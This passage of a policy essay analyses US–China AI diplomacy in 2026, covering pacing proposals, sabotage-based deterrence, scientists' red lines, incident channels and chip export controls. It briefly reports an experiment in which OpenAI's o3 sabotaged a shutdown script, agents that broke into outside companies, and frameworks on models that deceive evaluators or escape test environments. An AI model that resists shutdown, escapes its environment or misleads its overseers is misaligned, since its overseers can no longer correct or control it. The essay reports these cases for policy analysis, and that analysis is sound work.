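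Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check its training and safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Outside evaluation alone would be a rule of conduct, but a limit on the rate of progress is a capability limit, even though Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

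### What Amodei asks of China

Amodei's offer to China has four levels, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, is a rule of conduct. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic arms. The highest is a full pause.

He combines this offer with demands that Beijing finds hostile. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists them: no sales of advanced chips to China, action against chip smuggling, and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He reasons that a slowdown is safe for the United States only if China cannot use it to pull ahead. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reported that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was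 what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

To Beijing, this looks like an invitation to accept second place. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to a deal on pace that keeps it permanently behind. He wants Washington to encourage a deal that binds both sides by threatening to throttle trade. Such a deal would at least require each country to give something up. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, and that he gives far more space to chips than to sharing incident data with Beijing. The objection is fair when it comes to assurance, because export controls may reduce the harm if China cheats, but they give Beijing no reason to believe that the United States will stop.

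Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argued more firmly against a halt. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. For China, he again recommended combining safety coordination with export controls, and he praised the new incident channel.

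People who want stronger limits don't think this is enough. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws its competitors into a faster race. Others suspect large companies want rules that protect them from smaller rivals. Neither criticism shows that Amodei is wrong about the danger, but the second gives politicians an easy reason to ignore him.

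### Sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a way to limit capability without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power will act if a rival is building an AI system that could dominate it, because the rival might use the system against everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

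A threatened state therefore has reason to wreck the project first. It could corrupt a training run through hacking or an insider, and if that failed, it could attack the data centre or its power supply. A government that expects such an attack has little to gain from seeking a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. To make the arrangement more stable, they want governments to clarify how sabotage would escalate and to build large data centres far from cities.

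This approach doesn't require a signed agreement, a Senate vote or trust between the two countries. It also lets ordinary competition continue, because the threat applies only to attempts to gain dominance.

The main objection is that nobody knows when to strike. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its system, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that has already happened and that everybody can see. The decision to sabotage would rest on intelligence about activity inside a data centre that may also serve millions of ordinary customers. American officials have misjudged easier cases, overestimating how close Nazi Germany was to a nuclear bomb and, in the late 1950s, how many missiles the Soviet Union had. A government that waits for certainty may strike too late, but acting on a false alarm would mean attacking a nuclear-armed rival without cause, and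 the rival might strike back.

MIRI's treaty also ultimately relies on the threat of disruption, but all the parties would know in advance that a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP was forbidden and could trigger it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that states will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, and that it is safer to discuss the trigger beforehand. But if two governments can agree on a trigger and how to detect it, they have already settled much of what they would need to negotiate a limit.

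### Red lines from Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from both countries have already agreed on some limits. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five red lines for AI systems. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

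According to the statement, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. None should take steps to gain undue power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things. The scientists wanted developers to show that their systems would stay within these limits, and governments to register training runs above certain thresholds.

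Several of these red lines are capability limits, meaning that they restrict what a system is able to do and not only how people use it. They are harder to apply than they sound. Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors is consistent with the first red line as long as people approve and assist, but the statement does not define how much assistance is enough. The agents that broke into outside companies in July 2026 did little economic damage, but they suggest that some systems are close to the red line on cyberattacks or already past it.

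The statement is good evidence that experts in both countries can describe the danger of losing control of AI in the same terms. That matters because mutual assurance requires each side to believe that the other takes the danger seriously. The Chinese signers work mostly at prominent institutions and probably would not have taken part if Beijing had strongly opposed the project. But they do not speak for their government, and the two countries would find it harder to agree on who stops first than on what limits to set.

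### How the two governments answered

Trump rejected Amodei's call within days. He described efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported, and he also called the fear of AI a hoax. Trump and Bessent, who also warned about a Chinese lead, both described the winner's advantage as practically unlimited. In the race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the larger that advantage is, the less room there is for any agreement.

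Beijing's answer was less direct. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to contain China.

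Both were responding to an essay that linked a slowdown to restrictions on China, so their replies are weak evidence of how Beijing would answer a proposal that bound both countries equally. The Global Times editorial even warned that shutting China out of global AI innovation would increase the risk of loss of control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own warning about AI at the same time. The Los Angeles Times quotes his call for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. But he mainly described the danger that hostile forces might use AI against China's political system and infrastructure. A government with that fear wants stronger AI of its own as well as rules for the AI that others build.

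No public record shows that either government offered the other a joint halt in the autumn of 2026. The September summit produced only the dialogue and the incident channel, and neither president accepted a limit on development when they met again in November.

### After a shock

Advocates of a halt reply that political feasibility can change quickly. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to stop, but they want a complete plan ready in case leaders become so. The plan would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add the limits in stages. They think the narrow rules of 2026 could be a first step toward a halt.

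The events of 2026 give this reply some support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of faster development, but after the July breach he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Within two months, Amodei had changed his mind too. American voters may also favour slower development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

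These changes did not reach the two presidents, who had heard about the same breach and still refused to slow down. A bigger shock might persuade them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war, and by August 1963 Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But the ban still allowed underground tests, and both countries went on building weapons. A shock could also make the race worse. If Chinese officials mistook a runaway American system for an attack, they would be more likely to speed up their programme than to propose a halt.

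Relying on a shock to bring about limits also risks getting them too late. Scher and colleagues want limits before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards governments would have to control every computer able to run it as well as the training of new systems. A useful shock would have to come early enough and frighten both governments without doing irreparable harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States prepare without waiting for a shock, by using its existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to get verification measures ready.

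## The case for talking without signing

Some people who want Washington and Beijing to talk about AI don't want them to sign anything binding. One group fears that the United States would keep an agreement while China broke it or withdrew. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, instead thinks that binding agreements are probably out of reach and that it matters more for each country to get better at building AI safely.

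### The fear of being bound alone

A week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". The paper welcomes the talks but describes two ways a formal agreement could fail. A country may leave openly and build whatever it likes after the others have spent years planning around the limits, as Japan did when it quit the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934. Or it may stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention.

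The R Street Institute traces both failures to weak verification and how little countries risked by defecting, and it expects both problems to be worse for AI. Naval powers could limit tonnage, but a model's parameter count (the number of internal values set during training) is a poor guide to what the model can do. A research programme that obeys a treaty also looks much like one that violates it.

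Weak verification explains the secret cheating but not Japan's exit, which everyone knew about. The harm from an open exit depends on how long the other parties need to recover. If American companies kept their chips, staff and data centres while a limit was in force, they could resume training much faster than a navy could build battleships. That speed would help little if a lead of a few months could become permanent, but AI leads have been short so far.

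Trump's adviser David Sacks argued on Fox News in September against a slowdown, which he said China had already rejected. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind, so it would gain from a slowdown that only the United States observed.

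Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to apply arms control methods to AI. An inspector can count missiles, but one model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help a biologist on the same day without any change in the inventory. The two countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could not monitor or cap any of these. They disclose in a closing note that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and that the ideas in it came out of a conversation with the model.

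Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people as broadly as possible. This is hard to reconcile with their claim about counting, because a government that can track chips well enough to keep them out of China can also count many of them, and the strictest draft treaties would monitor chips. Their own evidence shows that the tracking is poor. Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services. Poor tracking would weaken a treaty as well as an embargo. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that even a leaky embargo slows China down, while a treaty with the same gaps might slow only the United States.

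An embargo, however, does nothing about an accident in an American laboratory. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a safety research group, tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of the most capable systems is very important. But o3 was an American model, so keeping chips from China would not have made it easier to shut down.

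### McGuire's ceiling

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, expects the two countries to need a negotiated agreement eventually. His *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations), written during Xi's September visit, calls an agreement governing AI development "exceedingly unlikely" under present conditions. He estimates that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, close enough for Beijing to believe it can still overtake them. Both governments also rank AI leadership above safety.

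He bases this forecast on the history of arms control. In his reading, the United States and the Soviet Union limited important weapons either when they were roughly equal overall or after one of them had given up on winning. His main example of giving up is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted those terms because he had concluded his country could not afford the race. McGuire therefore wants Washington to widen its lead until Beijing decides that it can't catch up and had better make a deal soon. Before the May summit, his *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* had recommended a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

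Under his plan, the United States would have to develop AI quickly to widen its lead, and a dangerous system could arrive before China gave up. Gorbachev also led a country in serious economic trouble, so his example is weak evidence of what Xi would do. In the race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the follower still sprinted when its chip supply was cut.

After the September summit, McGuire told a panel that its limited results might be close to the most the current relationship could allow, VOA reported. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His colleague Rush Doshi, who had hoped for slightly more, called the AI dialogue "thinner than expected" at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026), although expectations had been low.

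The military understanding that Bessent announced in November is an early test of this ceiling. If his account, as Reuters reported it, is right, the two countries could agree on a little more than they had in September, but they added only another rule of conduct. McGuire's history concerns limits on important weapons, so it does not rule out more rules of conduct. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union.

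### Do these objections reach rules of conduct?

The R Street Institute supports hotlines, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and would let the two sides look for common ground on military AI. It argues that none of these would hold back American development, so its objection is almost entirely to capability limits. It does worry that talks could drift towards such limits, especially with finance ministries in charge, because negotiators at a summit want something to announce. That has not happened yet. According to The Straits Times, the agenda Bessent set out in November consisted of testing methods, human judgment and the incident channel.

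The objection that China would cheat can also apply to some rules of conduct. If both governments promised not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, and Beijing then did so through hackers it could disown, the United States would have given up a weapon and received nothing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) favours diplomacy with China on military AI but concedes that Beijing complied poorly with the two countries' 2015 cybersecurity deal, which was also a rule of conduct. It responds to sceptics that talks can deter as well as accommodate, since they let Washington tell Beijing how it would respond to particular acts.

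Cheating on a warning rule does less damage. If American officials reported their incidents and Chinese officials stayed silent, the United States would have revealed some of its failures and received nothing in return, but it could then stop reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

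Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University raises an objection that is more troubling because it doesn't assume bad faith. In *Triumph or Procrastination?*, published in War on the Rocks, he writes that the notification mechanism is unlikely to be useful because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises. An official who needs approval from several superiors before calling may call too late for a warning to help. If a call goes unanswered, the United States is about where it was before, unless American commanders had come to take silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

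There is also some evidence against the claim that only American companies would face real rules. Sheehan describes China's AI regulations, which include mandatory registration and testing, as the most extensive and detailed in the world. But Beijing enforces them for its own purposes, above all to control information, so its domestic record doesn't show whether it would enforce rules it had agreed on with Washington.

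### Each country on its own track

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". He expects the most important decisions to be made within the two countries, with each government following its own interests. A government would require tests of dangerous models, whether or not the other did, because an accident would hurt its own people. Binding agreements would help, but the proposal doesn't depend on them.

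Talks would still have two uses, and the more practical one is to spread safety methods. Leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so a test that one side invents may help the other. Sheehan's examples are tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or intentionally evade human control. In May, the Carnegie Endowment had compared such tests to crash tests for cars, except that a model changes after release as developers update it and users find new things it can do. Tests in both countries were at an early stage and mostly lacked common standards.

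Americans would probably have more to teach at first, because research on the safety of frontier models is more established in the United States. But Sheehan thinks future breakthroughs could just as well come from China, and American officials could learn from how Chinese regulators update technical standards without greatly slowing innovation. He doesn't want Washington to copy China's controls on speech.

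The other use of talks is to find out what the rival understands. Without information about each other's safeguards, American leaders will assume that Beijing has dropped safety to win the race, and Chinese leaders will assume the same of Washington. Sheehan argues that even if neither side believes the other's promises, a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side's experts have thought hard about a risk and worked on guardrails. This doesn't guarantee that their government will act, but it improves an estimate of what it might do.

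Brookings recommends a technical exchange in which neither country makes binding commitments or has to match the other's policy decisions. Samm Sacks, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. Sacks said Trump and Xi did not need one, because simply acknowledging that AI endangers both countries would give others political room to act.

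### What to share

A method for finding a dangerous ability can also help someone build it, so Sheehan proposes weighing the two effects. If a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. If the experts judge a direct exchange too risky, they can talk about testing in more general terms.

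His figures show how favourable the trade could be. Suppose "25 percent safer" means a quarter less risk, and the two sides share ten such techniques whose effects multiply. The remaining risk would be about 6% of the original, and the model would be about 22% more capable. Real techniques would overlap, so both effects would be smaller. But small gains in capability add up, and an official who approved each exchange separately could miss the total.

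Nobody can measure either percentage, so in practice the test is a rule of thumb. It also doesn't specify whose safety counts. A filter that stops a Chinese model from helping terrorists design a pathogen protects Americans. A method that makes a Chinese targeting system less likely to malfunction lowers the risk of an accidental clash, but also gives the People's Liberation Army a better weapon. Knight and Singer's rule of sharing methods and withholding findings would exclude some exchanges that Sheehan's test allows, and it would be easier for officials to apply. Sheehan's test is better suited to cases where a method and a finding are hard to separate.

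### No safety in exchange for chips

Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse any Chinese offer to do more on safety in return for looser American controls on chips. Safety work has to continue as systems change, and he thinks a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly.

This argument is convincing for research, where effort is hard to see and easy to fake. It is less convincing for single acts that the other side can observe, such as publishing test results, because a government that wanted only the chips could still do those well enough. The stronger reason for the refusal may be that if safety measures earned concessions, each side would have an incentive to delay measures it would otherwise have taken without getting anything in return. The refusal is harder to sustain with Bessent and He Lifeng leading the talks, because they also bargain over tariffs and investment.

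### When one government neglects a shared danger

Parallel action works when a country gains more from adopting a safeguard than it gives up. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an AI accident would do 100 units of damage to each country, wherever it began, and that adopting a safeguard means losing 5 units in money and delay. If the safeguard lowers the chance of an accident by six percentage points, a government gains 6 units and should adopt it whatever its rival does. If it lowers the chance by only three points, the government gains 3 and will not adopt it, even though its rival would gain another 3.

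In that second case, both countries would be better off if both adopted the safeguard, since each would give up 5 and gain 6. But each would do better still if only the other adopted it. Talks can help a government that has underestimated a danger, but not one that understands the danger and lets the other country bear part of the burden. That would take a reciprocal rule, such as a requirement to test every frontier model, which need not slow development very much.

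The United States in 2026 was a hard case for Sheehan's idea. American companies and researchers understood the dangers of their own systems well and published a good deal about them. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) contrasts their warnings with the president's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, in which he compared worries about AI safety to other supposed hoaxes and said of AI that he would "encourage it, not rein it in". A Chinese official who met American experts that month could have been fully confident that they understood the dangers and still have had little confidence in what their government would do.

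Learning that the other side neglects safety still has some value. If American officials discovered that Chinese developers did not test whether their models could help people make pathogens, they could strengthen disease surveillance at home and raise the matter in the next round of talks. But the discovery could also confirm the fears the exchange was meant to ease and strengthen the case for racing faster.

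Both governments have acted separately, mostly to keep powerful models from users they don't trust. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto American licensing system, in which officials used export controls to decide who could use the most capable models. China was moving towards closed models and limiting access to approved users. Each government feared that the other would use its models against it. These measures show that self-interest can produce safeguards without a treaty, although Prescott notes that Washington quickly lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model.

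The record on loss of control is more limited. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that a new Chinese safety framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework recommends safety checks during training, but it is not binding. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, and they apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. They probably wouldn't cover a model used only in-house, so they might not apply to a Chinese accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

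## Beijing's view of AI agreements and the dispute over chips and models

China's domestic rules and the international rules Beijing proposes both leave Chinese companies free to build more capable systems. Chinese officials want governments to keep AI under human control, spread it more evenly and stop citing national security as a reason to withhold it. The United States cites national security when it restricts chips. The two governments therefore disagree about whether a country can withhold technology from a rival and still ask that rival for restraint.

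### What Beijing asks for

Xi set out China's official position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It says that AI should always remain under human control, that people should be able to review and trace what it does, and that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use it. The initiative supports UN talks on an international body to govern AI and calls for developing countries to have a larger voice. It also opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and one-sided measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi announced the initiative.

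In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Beijing says the organization would support the UN's work, but China would probably have more influence over it than over UN bodies in Geneva or New York. Washington is unlikely to join, since it voted against even a panel of scientists at the UN.

Xi appealed to developing countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He offered to help poorer countries develop their own AI and later proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These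 offers would give the countries an alternative to costly Western systems and give Chinese developers more users.

None of these proposals would cap AI development. A cap that held some countries below the level others have already reached would be hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI.

Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Shenzhen on 7 November 2026 that competition over AI could stay within bounds and need not be zero-sum. According to 吳's *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*, he joked that China could not steal America's rice bowl because Americans eat with knives and forks. He also wanted both countries to stop stretching the idea of national security and to remove barriers to exchanges in technology and education. He discussed how countries compete and did not propose limits on what they build.

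Three days later, China's current ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent. He called for more cooperation in trade and technology and for careful handling of differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Bessent's plans for AI at that dinner were narrower: an incident channel, an exchange of testing methods and practices for keeping humans in command.

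Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, set out a more specific Chinese agenda. Its post, reprinted by the financial site 华尔街见闻 as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists three tasks for the November dialogue. The governments should agree on how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They should decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. They should also bring more countries into the discussion.

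Yuyuan Tantian cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The post doesn't commit the government, but its requests go further than either official text from September. Those texts set no deadlines and no consequences for silence. The post doesn't mention chips or a cap on development.

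### Why a cap can look like a freeze

When American executives called for slower development in September, Chinese state media described the idea as containment. A cap could look that way from Beijing because American companies have more compute than Chinese companies. The ratio may be greater than 10 to 1, based on Epoch AI's figures on who owns the world's AI compute.

| Form of cap | American compute after three years | Chinese compute after three years | Effect |
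|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips for either side | 10 | 1 | The gap stays at 9 units |
| Growth of at most 50% a year | 33.8 | 3.4 | The ratio stays the same and the gap grows to about 30 units |
| No training run above half a unit | No limit | No limit | Both can train equally large models, but American companies can run many more copies |

The ban on new chips and the limit on growth would both keep China at a tenth of the American level. Only the ceiling on training runs would let Chinese developers catch up with the best American models. Even then, American companies would have far more chips left over for research and serving customers, and export controls would make it hard for China to close that gap. Amodei's plan combines a limit on growth with tighter chip controls, so Chinese companies might not get enough chips to grow even at the permitted rate.

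China has rejected a limit on similar grounds before. In 1963 it denounced the partial nuclear test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and the next year it tested its own bomb. It signed a full test ban in 1996, after 45 tests. Beijing's refusal of limits on AI may likewise depend on how far behind it thinks it is.

A cap that favours the United States could still be better for China than an unrestricted race. Export controls already hold China back, and an accident with an American system could harm China too. An equal ceiling on training runs might suit China better than the current situation, unless Beijing expects Chinese chipmakers to catch up soon.

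### Chips for sale, with few deliveries

The United States loosened its controls on chips before tightening them again. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The next month, the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the results on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Between December and May, the department approved 879,000 H200s and comparable chips from the American company AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two Chinese technology companies on the Pentagon's list of firms allegedly backed by China's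 military.

Few of these chips seem to have reached China. By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been very few. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

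The figures don't show whether American conditions or a lack of Chinese orders did more to hold sales down. A licence application to ship 3.4 million chips suggests that sellers expected strong demand, but it doesn't show that customers had ordered that many. Beijing also has a reason to discourage purchases, because it wants Chinese companies to support Chinese chipmakers.

Some Chinese buyers apparently commented on the US terms for chip sales through Nvidia in 2026, the same year that the two governments left chips out of their AI talks. Early that year, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed terms, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then explained the Chinese companies' position on a call with US agencies. This account comes from the House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia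 lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It's unclear whether the department adopted any of the suggestions.

### The limit on rented compute

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that rented compute could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that the institute expected the share to reach almost a third by the end of 2027, with smuggled chips adding another 7%. These are forecasts for a trade that is hard to observe, but they help to explain why Washington moved to restrict remote access.

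The Commerce Department released its rule on 16 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

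At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into DeepSeek-R1. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute for substantial work, but building a frontier model that way would be slow. They could try to rent from several data centres, although the rule adds together sites that share computing resources or workloads.

The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts to provide this much compute to Chinese companies, its owner will need a licence. Data centres that already did so have 90 days from 19 November to get one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies also need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the parties report the shipment. Computers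 used only to recommend products or posts are exempt.

To Beijing, this looks like a limit on compute that only China has to obey. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In June, after Washington closed other gaps in its chip rules, the ministry only urged it to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

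Politico reported that Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had pushed through the new rule, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Department said it had written the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Copying models and losing access to them

Washington is also concerned about the models themselves. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Only Anthropic has the full account records, so outsiders can't easily check the numbers. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Using these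 chips would not prove smuggling, because a company could have rented them abroad.

A ban on distillation would be a rule of conduct, since it would forbid one way of copying models and leave both countries free to build their own. But it would mostly restrict China, which is behind, so Beijing would probably want something in return. Better access to chips is an obvious request.

American export controls also interrupted foreign access to some finished models in June 2026, including two of Anthropic's. The direct loss to China was probably small because Anthropic did not offer its services there. But the episode supported Xi's case for open-source models, since a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it after its maker cuts off new users.

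Chinese developers also worry about losing access to the American market. Singh cites a source at a leading Chinese laboratory who feared that Washington might restrict or ban Chinese open models. A ban could keep some unsafe models away from American businesses, but criminals could still download them elsewhere.

### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Sheehan opposes making AI safety work part of a bargain over chip controls, arguing that a government that does safety work only as a concession will do it badly. American negotiators also left chip controls out of the New York talks on AI. In his November interview with CNBC, Bessent described an understanding on military AI and said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

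A practical reason to refuse such a trade is that the United States cannot take back a chip it has sold. Beijing could stop reporting incidents the next day and keep using the chip, which may work for years. Renting out compute would be safer, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. Washington restricted that form of access in November, but it could still grant licences and withdraw them if China broke a rule.

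Trump can't easily argue that chips are too dangerous to bargain over, because he has already agreed to H200 sales in exchange for a share of the money. He also told Fox News that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But his administration can still reasonably refuse to sell the best chips in exchange for a promise it can't verify.

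Critics of the controls think they make cooperation on safety impossible. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the *Cairo Review*, traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can manage AI by managing the chips it needs. Early supporters of this idea worried about misuse by anyone, but American policy came to focus on China. The essay argues that this focus has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to, because safeguards cannot work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies.

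The essay also warns that the controls could make a conflict over Taiwan more likely. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, and Beijing might consider acting against the island if it thought American companies were close to a decisive lead. An incident channel would do little to ease that fear, which is about deliberate development rather than accidents.

The essay plays down the military risk from chip sales on the grounds that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the armed forces. The Straits Times later cited a Reuters report that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200 chips in October 2026, although it was on an American export blacklist. The purchase shows that controls aimed at military users can fail, though not that the civilian companies work for the army.

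Export controls also create a problem for a cap on compute. Under most caps, China would have to declare its chips. An honest declaration could expose smuggled chips and the dealers who supplied them, and Washington could use that information to cut off the supply. Beijing would have much less reason to hide its chips if it could buy them legally. A warning about a malfunctioning AI system, by contrast, needn't reveal which chips the system ran on.

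### Agreements reached under chip controls

The record since 2023 lets one compare the chip dispute with the progress of the AI talks.

| Period | Chip dispute | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | The United States tightens its controls | A month later the presidents agree that experts should meet |
| May 2024 | Chinese delegates complain about the controls in Geneva | The two sides hold no second round |
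| November and December 2024 | Washington widens the controls weeks after the Lima summit, and China bans exports of some minerals to the United States | The presidents reach the nuclear commitment before the new controls |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | Washington permits H200 sales, but few chips arrive | The governments set up a dialogue and agree on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Washington limits rented compute | Xi still receives Trump and asks for coordination on AI risks |

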